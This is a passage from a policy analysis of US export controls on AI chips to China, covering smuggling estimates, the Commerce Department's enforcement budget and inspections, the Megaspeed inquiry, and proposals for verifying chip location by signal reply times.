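With Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e for *S* and an assumed threefold gain in efficiency each year, the delay depends mainly on which other chips can do the job:

| Chips that can do the job | Compute with smuggling | Compute without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in China, plus rented chips | 2.89 million H100e | 2.23 million | 3 months |
| All chips in China | 1.86 million | 1.2 million | 5 months |
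| Only Nvidia chips well suited to training | 877,000 | 217,000 | 15 months |

The calculation is crude. It holds China's compute constant when it is growing, and it assumes that a developer could use the whole stock. But it shows that the two sides disagree mainly about how well Huawei's chips and rented chips can replace smuggled ones. If they are good substitutes, stopping all the smuggling would have delayed China by a few months. If they are poor substitutes, the delay would have been more than a year, which is a long time in AI.

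Faster progress in efficiency weakens the controls, as the sceptics argue. If efficiency improved tenfold each year instead of threefold, every delay in the table would be about half as long.

A method that gets three times as much out of a chip in Shenzhen will usually do the same for a chip in Texas once it is public, so it leaves the ratio between the two countries' useful compute unchanged. DeepSeek's efficiency gains should therefore matter less to someone who mainly cares about the American lead than to someone who worries about a particular dangerous capability, such as help with making weapons, because efficiency increases the number of groups that can reach that capability.

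Companies also need chips to run AI services, and ChinaTalk's estimate of demand assigns more than three times as many chips to this as to training. A country short of chips could train an excellent model but be unable to run it for everyone who wants it. Efficient methods also reduce the computing power each request needs, but companies may respond by offering more services, so a limit on chips would still restrict how widely they can use AI.

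### Is the problem too small to be a priority?

Smuggled compute is small next to American compute. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), nearly eight times the median estimate for all compute smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch AI concluded there that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come significantly closer to the largest American cloud companies.

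The smuggled share is also shrinking quickly as new chips are produced. By Epoch AI's count, the compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone may add 23 million in 2026. The 660,000 smuggled H100e would then fall from 3% of the world's compute to about 1.5%, not counting new smuggling or other companies' chips. The 466,000 smuggled chips cost about $14 billion, at $31,000 each. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data centre revenue for a single quarter of 2026, so two years of smuggling equalled about twelve days of its recent data centre sales.

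This is strong evidence that smuggling will not put China ahead, but the controls also aim, more modestly, to limit how much compute Chinese developers and the Chinese military have. The relevant comparison for that aim is with China's own supply, where the smuggled share is perhaps ten times as large. The 660,000 H100e was about as much compute as xAI had, though in China the chips are spread among an unknown number of owners.

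A harder objection is that the US government is chasing smugglers for compute it is also willing to license. It reportedly approved up to 100,000 H200s for each of ten Chinese companies, or a million H100e in all, though most were supposed to stay outside the mainland. That total is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The usual answer is that licensed chips, unlike smuggled ones, have known buyers and come with conditions. This difference matters a great deal for compute governance, but it does little to limit how much compute China has in total.

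Remote access may be a larger gap in the export controls than smuggling. ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access is more than twice its median for smuggling, and the rented clusters contain some of the newest chips. Grunewald relayed an estimate that one cluster that Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia would reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100e, almost as much computing power as all the smuggled chips combined. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent such chips without breaking any US rule.

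Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One of his readers objected, probably correctly, that the delay should not prevent this. During training, chips constantly exchange data with others in the same data centre, while the developer in China only has to send the training data once and collect the results. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

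Rented chips are easier to govern than smuggled ones because somebody outside China still controls them. The cloud company knows who is paying and can cut the customer off, and the US government can change the rules, as it has now done. The government can do little about a smuggled server in Shenzhen. A rented H100e is therefore a smaller loss of control than a smuggled one, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the case for prioritizing remote access over smuggling.

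The two problems are also hard to separate. Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese customers and is under investigation for smuggling, and a buyer who loses access to rented chips may turn to smuggled ones. On balance, the evidence does not suggest that smuggling is the main source of China's compute, but it does support making enforcement a priority for anyone who thinks chip controls are worthwhile, because controls that miss a third of the chips in China are much weaker than they look.

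### What researchers still need to find out

Knowing how many chips a dangerous capability requires would help most. If a few thousand are enough, no realistic amount of enforcement will keep them out of China, and governments would do better to prepare for the capability's arrival. If it takes hundreds of thousands in one place, enforcement has a good chance of working, because orders that large and the electricity the chips would use are both easy to notice.

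Researchers also know little about who ends up with the chips. The known buyers include universities, traders and an electrical appliance company, but large AI developers have good reason to hide such purchases. If most smuggled chips are in clusters of a few hundred, they are mainly useful for running models and small experiments. But if two or three developers have each collected tens of thousands, investigators should concentrate on the brokers who supply them.

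The value of enforcement also depends on how well Huawei's chips work for training, as the difference between a 5-month and a 15-month delay shows. On paper, Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and Epoch AI thinks its real performance is even lower because the software is less mature. Independent tests on large training runs would be more useful than another estimate of production. If the chips work well, it will be less important to stop smuggled Nvidia servers and more important to stop smuggled memory and dies.

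Finally, nobody knows how much smuggling legal sales replace. If each licensed H200 displaces a smuggled chip, licences add nothing to China's compute and give the US a record of who has the chips, but if few do, licences add to China's total. The year 2026 offers an unusually good test, because legal supply opened in January, was still minimal in mid-July, grew by mid-August and stopped by November. Researchers could track resellers' asking prices in China for H200s and B200s through the year. If prices clearly fell after the summer deliveries and rose after the halt, that would suggest buyers treat legal and smuggled chips as substitutes.

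## Can the Commerce Department enforce the rules?

The Commerce Department can uncover large smuggling schemes, but it has often done so only after thousands of servers had moved. BIS, its export control agency, has more money and staff than in 2025, though far less than it has asked for. A shortage of inspectors is probably not the main reason inspections fail. The government says inspectors visited both companies at the centre of the largest alleged schemes, and that in one case the smugglers showed them replica servers. Inspections would improve more if inspectors could choose which servers to examine and could recognise fakes than if they made more visits of the same kind.

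### Money and staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls on AI chips and on many other goods with both civilian and military uses. In mid-2025 it had about 150 criminal investigators, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work typically had 6 to 10.

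News reports often give the budget that the administration has requested, but Congress decides what BIS gets, and the difference has been large:

| | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 actual | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |
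| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 30 | 25 | 65 |

The years are US fiscal years, which begin in October. The enforcement budget and positions for 2025 are the ones Congress had set for 2024.

BIS may not have received all of its $191 million in 2025. That March the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had labelled emergency funding, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee questioned whether the administration had the authority to withhold the money. A few months later the administration asked for the largest budget increase in BIS's history.

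Congress approved less than BIS requested. A Senate committee approved $211 million for 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. BIS got $44 million of the extra $112 million it wanted, or about 39%, and seems to have gained 52 of the 226 enforcement positions it asked for.

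The request for 2027 is even larger. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) reports that BIS wants 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 40 more export control officers, who carry out inspections abroad. The 290 agents apparently include the 40 officers, because otherwise the total number of enforcement positions would be higher than BIS says. This time Congress may come close to the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but it was still a bill in November 2026.

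Southeast Asia, where most of the known transit countries are, has had very few export control officers. On its *ECO* page for Singapore, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists one regional office for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand. BIS had 12 officers in ten cities in mid-2025, so at most three were in Singapore. There may have been only one, since the office's contact address is for a single "Regional Export Control Officer". The office's territory included the Bangkok company that allegedly bought around 10,000 Super Micro servers worth $2.5 billion, and Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) gives a newer figure of 25 officials abroad but doesn't break it down by region.

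Nvidia's data centre sales were $107.6 billion in one quarter, which would be about 3.5 million chips at $31,000 each. At that rate, five hours of those sales equal BIS's annual funding.

This comparison overstates how hard the job is, though. Many of the chips stay in the United States, and many others go to large cloud companies that have little reason to smuggle. Company-1 and Megaspeed alone account for 89% of the compute in Epoch AI's database of alleged cases, so BIS could have made a big difference by watching a few dozen large buyers closely.

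CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported deals, and that this was more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. CNAS used an enforcement budget of $55 million, which appears to be only the part that the government classifies as defence-related. The profits are about 1.6 times the full enforcement budget of $86 million.

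### Do bigger fines pay for more agents?

BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, Kessler told Congress, and by July 2026 its administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025. The *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) calls this an eighteen-fold increase "over the Biden administration". That is misleading because 2024 was an unusually low year. In April 2023, also under Biden, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million, nearly as much as BIS's total for 2025.

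Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would bring in more in fines than they cost. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support staff at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per person. BIS says each of its agents has generated an average of $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012. On those numbers, the fines would far exceed the cost.

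But the average depends on a few huge cases, such as the $1.19 billion penalty against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2017. In fiscal year 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines totaled roughly $11.5 million, or about $77,000 per agent. A new agent would also probably bring in less than average, since BIS presumably pursues the most valuable cases first.

The recent big fines did not come from chip smugglers either. Kessler named three settlements: $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence over chip design software, and $36 million from Bosch over electronics and automotive software. All three are established companies that can pay and want to keep doing business with the United States. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, which fits CNAS's claim that several of the smuggling deals reported in 2024 could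 each have led to a penalty of over $200 million. A penalty that size would be hard to collect from a shell company with no assets. The best financial argument for more agents therefore has little to do with smuggling, and the case for using them against smugglers has to rest on national security.

BIS may also be neglecting cheaper ways to get companies to comply. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. *More Guards, No Guides*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, criticizes the agency's announcement of its 2027 request for omitting any mention of guidance or support for exporters. Such help matters because honest sellers stop more shipments than agents do, and they need to know what to look for.

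### How smugglers can pass an inspection

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, and that the buyer is genuine. BIS completed more than 1,440 of them in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, for all types of goods. The 12 officers abroad share this work with agents based in the United States, who travel to countries that have no officer. If the 12 officers had done all the checks themselves, each would have made about 120 visits, or about one every two working days.

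The officer starts with a suspect shipment or company, perhaps because of a tip or something odd in the export records. BIS then arranges a visit with the company, usually with the local government's knowledge or help. At the site, the officer compares the goods with the paperwork, checks serial numbers and asks how the buyer is using the equipment. If the check goes badly, BIS can restrict further sales to that company. Officers can also visit before a sale to see whether the buyer has a real business and somewhere to put the goods.

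Inspections work well against a careless smuggler, who has an empty warehouse and no explanation for it, but a careful one can fill the warehouse with replicas. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that non-working replicas were allegedly used to pass US inspections in the Super Micro case. An inspector who only counted boxes would not have detected the substitution.

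Checking serial numbers is not much more reliable. In 2024, *The Information* reported that a Super Micro customer had copied the serial numbers of its Nvidia servers and attached them to other servers. The inspectors worked for Super Micro, not the government, but a government officer who read the same labels would have reached the same conclusion.

An inspector can expose a non-working replica by switching it on. A working server with a copied label would pass that test, so the inspector would have to open it or run a calculation that only the expensive chips can finish quickly. The inspector could also check the chip's identity electronically, using methods related to those for checking its location remotely.

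Even a perfect inspection shows only that the servers were there that day. The buyer can ship them to China a week later, so passing one inspection is weak evidence that it still has chips it received a year ago.

### How many servers does an inspector need to test?

An inspector does not have to examine every server. Suppose that 10% of a company's servers are missing and that the inspector picks servers at random from a complete list. Each pick has a 90% chance of landing on a server that is still there. The chance that *n* picks all do so is 0.9ⁿ, and for 29 picks that is

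0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

So 29 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. This is the same calculation that CNAS used for its proposed national registry of chips, applied to one company. The number of tests depends on the share of servers missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is large:

| Share of servers missing | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
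|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 37% | 7 |
| 50% | 5 |

The 37% row matches Megaspeed's case if the 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia did not find at first were really missing from the 136,000 that Megaspeed had imported. The last row fits the allegation that most of Company-1's servers went to China. Sampling should catch schemes that big very easily, which raises the question of what went wrong.

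The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the servers. If the company chooses, it will show 29 servers that it still has, and the chance of finding that one is missing falls to zero. The inspector also needs a list from someone other than the company, ideally the manufacturer's record of every serial number it shipped. The company could leave the servers that went to China off its own list.

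The other assumption is that the inspector can tell a real server from a replica. If a replica stands in for every missing server and the inspector recognises replicas half the time, the chance of finding a gap with 29 tests drops from 95% to 77%. If the inspector recognises one replica in ten, the chance falls to 25%. An inspector who never recognises replicas could test every server and still find no gap.

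With a good list and a reliable test, the work would be manageable. At 20 minutes per server, 29 tests take less than ten hours. If Southeast Asia has 100 large buyers of AI chips and BIS visits each of them twice a year, it would make 200 visits. At three working days per visit, including travel and paperwork, that is 600 days a year, or about three full-time officers. BIS could probably have managed this even with its 2026 budget. The calculation leaves out small shell companies, which are far more numerous and may disappear before anyone visits.

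### Unannounced visits

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise companies can move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors already make such inspections alongside their scheduled visits. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this argument requires little of it.

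Missing servers would incriminate a company in a chip inspection, so the bigger danger is usually that it will bring servers in before the visit, rather than take them away. With a month's notice, a company could borrow real servers from a partner, or move its own from a site that BIS had inspected the week before. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms and takes time to install, so this would be difficult to do for a large fleet with only a day's notice. Visiting all of a company's sites on the same day would also stop it from showing the same servers twice.

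Unannounced inspections work less well if replica servers are already in the racks, and a smuggler who expects inspections could leave them there permanently. Inspectors would therefore also have to test the servers properly.

The main obstacle is that a BIS officer has no police powers in Malaysia or Thailand and cannot enter a private data centre without permission. Sending officials to search a company without telling the local government would also cause a diplomatic incident and would risk the cooperation BIS needs for its ordinary checks. When BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, they went with Singaporean law enforcement officials.

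BIS has some leverage over those who refuse. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of buyers it has been unable to verify. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which restricts sales much more severely. The threat is serious for a company that wants to keep buying American technology. But four months is plenty of time to prepare a warehouse for an inspection, and a front company that has already shipped its servers may not care about being listed.

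Contracts could get around some of these limits. As a condition of sale, a seller could require the buyer to accept inspections at a day's notice and to let inspectors visit every site and run tests. Because the buyer would already have agreed, the local government would only have to tolerate the visit. Inspectors who work for the seller have a conflict of interest, since their employer loses a customer if the result is bad, so it would be better for the contract to also admit BIS or an independent auditor.

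### What sellers have to find out about their customers

US export rules forbid a seller to go ahead with a sale if it knows that the buyer will break the rules, but they do not require it to investigate every customer from scratch. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the buyer will break the rules, and prosecutors can infer it from evidence that a company deliberately avoided finding out. So a seller that notices a warning sign has to resolve it before shipping.

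In April 2025, Singapore's authorities similarly advised companies to screen their end users and watch for red flags such as unusual shipping arrangements, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore Warns Companies About Using It to Circumvent Other Nations' Chip Export* (2025).

A customer's ownership is one of the harder things to check. Recent BIS guidance treats any company whose parent is headquartered in China as if it were located there too, wherever it operates. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* says that confirming a Southeast Asian company's ultimate owner is "far from straightforward" because many Chinese technology firms have complex structures. A seller may have to trace several layers of holding companies in countries that do not publish the names of shareholders. Checking ownership would also not expose every scheme, because a smuggler can pay a locally owned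 company to place the order.

Sellers would do better to ask about electricity. An eight-chip server needs roughly 10 kilowatts, so a customer that orders 1,000 of them needs about 10 megawatts, before cooling. The customer should be able to name the building and show a contract for the power, which the seller can confirm with the landlord or the utility. The Bangkok company's orders would have taken up a large part of Thailand's data centre capacity, which should have worried anyone who calculated the power they needed. A front company that runs a real data centre could still pass this check by buying enough servers to use 10 megawatts and installing only half of them, but it could not buy ten times what the site can hold.

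Vetting also fails when sellers do not warn each other about suspicious customers. If the December indictment is right, Super Micro's compliance staff put Megaspeed on hold about four months before Nvidia stopped selling to it. Companies are reluctant to share their suspicions because of confidentiality and the risk of a lawsuit. BIS could pass on such warnings if sellers had to report the customers they turned away.

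CNAS recommends that chipmakers and distributors check their customers much more thoroughly, demand the same of any distributor they sell to, and tell BIS what they are doing. This makes sense because sellers see the orders first, and Nvidia has far more money for the work than BIS. But a seller profits from a diverted chip as much as from any other, so stricter vetting is likely to last only if sellers expect a penalty for doing it badly. So far, none of the large penalties that BIS has publicised is for failing to vet a buyer of AI chips.

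### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is the best-documented example of how BIS handles a major suspect. The Commerce and Justice Departments gave the official timeline in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, after a week of damaging news reports. Commerce investigators opened an inquiry in 2024, after monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

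The departments did not disclose what the agents found. They call the visit an "enforcement action", and a criminal investigation followed, so the visit probably did not resolve the agents' concerns.

The events of August 2025 are more controversial. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* account, which relies mostly on unnamed officials. In this account, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials about the Megaspeed case and said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission to contact them. The officials declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

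A Commerce Department official gave Reuters a similar account, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Nvidia replied that it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement.

Companies normally talk to their regulators, and Nvidia had a legitimate interest in knowing whether it could trust a large customer. Contacting the investigators on an open case, with their boss's apparent approval, is more troubling, because staff may feel pressure even if nobody asks them for anything. The public evidence suggests that the investigators resisted any pressure, and no one has produced evidence that the emails changed the course of the inquiry.

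Later in 2025 the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand back so that two sets of investigators don't interview the same witnesses or reveal evidence too early, so the pause alone is not suspicious. The Justice Department has since charged Shuwei Shao with diverting servers on Megaspeed's behalf, which suggests that the request was not meant to bury the case.

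The doubts about independence come partly from Jensen Huang's relationship with the administration. Roll Call describes him as a close ally. *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned later that month, after President Trump and technology executives urged the board to bring him back. If so, the president publicly supported the head of a company whose sales were part of a criminal investigation. That is a good reason for someone outside the administration to review the case, but it isn't evidence that anyone interfered.

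The delay in restricting Megaspeed is harder to defend. BIS inspected the company in June 2025 but did not add it to the Entity List until November 24, 2026, 17 months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick for not acting sooner. Trump defended Lutnick but said "he might have delayed it".

Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting suspects, but Megaspeed had known it was under suspicion since the agents interviewed its chief executive. BIS could also have restricted sales to Megaspeed without a public announcement, by sending "is informed" letters to Nvidia, Super Micro and other sellers. Nvidia, which says it received no such letter, stopped its direct sales voluntarily. But prosecutors allege that Super Micro's Liaw was still asking Shao for orders in July 2025. Letters might not have stopped the orders other companies secretly placed for Megaspeed,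 but they would have made those orders riskier for everyone involved.

Megaspeed's listing reportedly lacked a clause that BIS usually includes, though this matters less than the 17 months the listing took. The company now needs a licence for Nvidia's latest chips, but the missing clause would also have covered lower-end graphics cards, high-bandwidth memory and related hardware.

Singapore's government asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help with its investigation in September 2025 and complains that it received "limited information or assistance". US prosecutors may have been protecting evidence, but they were asking a lot of a partner whose officials had helped inspect the company three months earlier.

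Members of both parties in Congress are now investigating. On November 4, 2026, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang for a closed briefing. On November 19, two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick requesting documents by December 1 and asking whether the department had let Nvidia interfere with enforcement. After Huang's interview that day, Meeks said Congress also needed to learn why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns.

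Gioino reports that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS had sent since January 2025. The list would show whether BIS had used these letters, its quickest tool, against suspected smugglers. If BIS sent letters about other companies but not about Megaspeed, officials would have to explain why.

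### Which reforms would help most?

In 2025, CNAS mainly proposed more money for BIS, better data on where chips go, and more help from intelligence agencies. These proposals address different weaknesses, and more money may be the least important of the three for inspections.

More staff would help with investigations. An agent with 23 cases cannot spend months going through one company's messages and bank records, which is how prosecutors seem to have built the Super Micro case. Kessler says his officials have more leads than they can handle. The two departments count 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the current administration, up to mid-November 2026. That number is respectable for such a small agency, but small for a trade that probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips. New agents take time to recruit and train, so the positions Congress may fund for 2027 would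 do little before 2028.

Better data would make each visit more useful. CNAS proposes that BIS require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip, and argues that BIS already has the legal power to do so. The notifications would give inspectors the independent list of servers they need for random sampling. Smugglers would not report their shipments to China, but the last company that reported owning a server would have to produce it or explain where it went. A false notification would also be easier to prove in court than a conspiracy conducted over encrypted apps.

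The rule should create little extra work for honest companies, since manufacturers already record serial numbers and one notification can cover several thousand chips. Enforcing the rule on foreign owners is harder. A company in Thailand that resells its used servers may never have heard of BIS, so chips would probably drop out of the records as they got older.

Intelligence agencies could help BIS decide where to look. CNAS suggests making export enforcement a top intelligence priority and setting up a joint team to share leads with BIS. If the agencies found even one cluster of smuggled servers in China and got some of the serial numbers, investigators could trace the servers back to the companies that bought them. Prosecutors may not be able to use secret evidence in court, but BIS could use it to choose which companies to inspect. CNAS also proposes rewarding whistleblowers, which would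 bring in leads from people inside the trade.

All of this depends on governments in the transit countries, because they control access to the data centres. They can also bring cases under their own laws. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over $390 million in transactions, or perhaps 1,500 servers. Lying to a supplier about the end user can be fraud in Singapore, whether or not the country enforces American export controls. Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 also requires companies to notify the authorities 30 days in advance if they suspect misuse, according to MLex's *Malaysia requires permit for export, transshipment, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). Smugglers are unlikely to report themselves, but the rule gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a mislabelled server, as they did in Kuala Lumpur in 2026.

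Both countries also want data centres and the investment they bring, which limits how much they will inconvenience their own customers for the United States. They are more likely to help if the United States shares what it knows. Telling Singapore which servers to look for would cost almost nothing compared with posting 40 more officers abroad, and Singapore's police can enter buildings that BIS officers cannot.

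## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is close to a particular server by replying so quickly that the signal cannot have come from farther away. This is often enough to prove that the chip is not in China. The method, called ping-based location verification, can't show that a chip is in China, because a slow reply may only mean a bad connection. Smuggled chips would probably not reply at all. The method would mainly help investigators by clearing most exported chips, leaving far fewer buyers to visit. Researchers have built prototypes, and Nvidia has built software on the same principle, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large scale against people trying to defeat it.

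### How reply time limits distance

The check needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location. It has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer gave to that chip alone, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that the signature belongs to that chip.
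4. The landmark works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Nobody can prepare a reply in advance, because the number is new each time. Another computer can't reply for the chip without the key. The timer runs on the landmark, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

The signal has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

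Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so the round trip is about 5,200 km. If a landmark in Singapore sends a signal to a chip in Shenzhen, it therefore cannot receive a reply in less than about 17 milliseconds through empty space, or 26 milliseconds through fibre.

If a chip that should be in Malaysia replies to the Singapore landmark in 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of the landmark. That rules out all of mainland China, including Shenzhen.

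A reply that takes 40 milliseconds puts the chip within 6,000 km, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But the chip may be nearer, because a congested network or a roundabout route could have slowed the reply.

This asymmetry makes the method hard to cheat. A smuggler could set up a computer in Singapore to relay the landmark's messages to a chip in Shenzhen, but the trip to Shenzhen and back would add delay. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a computer's address from websites, also only add delay.

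The 17-millisecond limit is safer to rely on than the 26-millisecond one because it assumes that signals travel at the speed of light, which nothing can exceed. The 26-millisecond limit assumes that they travel through fibre, and someone with enough money might send them faster over radio or laser links, which carry signals at close to the full speed of light.

### Why one landmark is not enough

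As a common rule of thumb, internet traffic travels at four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 km per millisecond, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. A chip that really was in Bangkok, about 1,430 km from Singapore, would typically take 21 or 22 milliseconds to reply to the Singapore landmark. That is too slow to rule out the chip being in Shenzhen.

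The same rule gives a rough estimate of a landmark's useful range. If an honest chip is *r* km away, its reply takes long enough for light to have travelled 9*r*/4 km, so the landmark can only be used to show that the chip is within that distance. To rule out China, 9*r*/4 must be less than the distance from the landmark to the nearest Chinese territory, which means *r* must be less than four-ninths of that distance.

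| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Reply time that rules out China | Typical range for clearing honest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,980 km (Hainan) | Under 13 ms | 880 km |
| Bangkok | 830 km (Yunnan) | Under 5.5 ms | 370 km |
| West coast of Taiwan | 130 km (Fujian) | Under 0.9 ms | 58 km |

The table leaves out the disputed islands in the South China Sea and assumes that the chip replies instantly. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 150 km to its apparent distance from the landmark. That hardly matters in Singapore, but in Taiwan a chip that needs a millisecond could never pass this test, even in the same building as the landmark.

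Engineers can get a tighter estimate by measuring how the network performs. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal informed by interviews with seven computer scientists, describes how this would work. The landmarks first ping each other across known distances. These measurements produce a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measurements falling below it. Each landmark then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply. The landmarks' combined results show the region where the chip probably is.

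Researchers located machines to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. But both places have excellent networks, and neither borders China. In countries with less developed networks, internet providers may route domestic traffic through a neighbouring country, which makes delays a poor guide to distance. Accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing, according to the proposal itself.

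The curve is also less certain than the simple speed limit, because the true distance is greater than the curve allows in roughly one measurement in twenty. A smuggler with an unusually fast private connection could try to produce such a measurement on purpose. For most of Southeast Asia, it would be better to install more landmarks and rely on the speed of light. Taiwan and northern Vietnam are so close to China that regulators would probably need to use the curve or send inspectors.

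### Keys, firmware and trusted servers

A fast reply proves only that the chip's secret key is near the landmark. If someone copied the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Smugglers have physical access to their chips, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a person with such access might be able to extract the key.

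Every chip has its own key, however. If extracting a key takes an expert a day in a laboratory, doing so for each of the 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case would not be a practical way to hide them. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would be far more serious.

Tee and Happel suggest identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. No two chips are exactly alike, and the small differences between them can be measured. In small-scale tests, their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. It would have to be extremely reliable to work on a large scale, because with an error rate of 0.1% it would misidentify 1,000 chips in every million.

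The firmware, the basic software built into the chip, also has to be secure. It must sign only for the chip it runs on and reject altered versions of itself. Most GPUs can't run the check alone, so the server's CPU handles the messages, and the firmware has to prevent the CPU from copying the key. The chip must also stop owners from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against this is probably inadequate, so a secure system might need new chips.

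The landmarks have to be trustworthy, since whoever controls one can report any reply time they like. If a single fast reply is enough to clear a chip, one dishonest landmark operator can clear every smuggled chip in the world. Requiring two or three landmarks with different operators to agree would solve most of this problem, but would require more landmarks.

Researchers disagree about who should run them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the job to chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers an independent organisation certified by BIS. CSET has the better argument, because a chipmaker that reports a missing chip may lose a customer.

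### What if a chip stops replying?

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can block the messages altogether rather than let the chip reply slowly. The system therefore works only if someone has a list of the chips that should be replying, a deadline for each one, and the authority to ask the owner of any chip that misses its deadline what happened.

Many chips that haven't been smuggled will also fail to reply. Some will still be in their boxes, some will be in data centres deliberately kept off the internet, and some will break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, out of a million exported chips, about 4,500 would permanently stop replying each year, or nearly 90 a week, which is more than BIS could investigate one by one.

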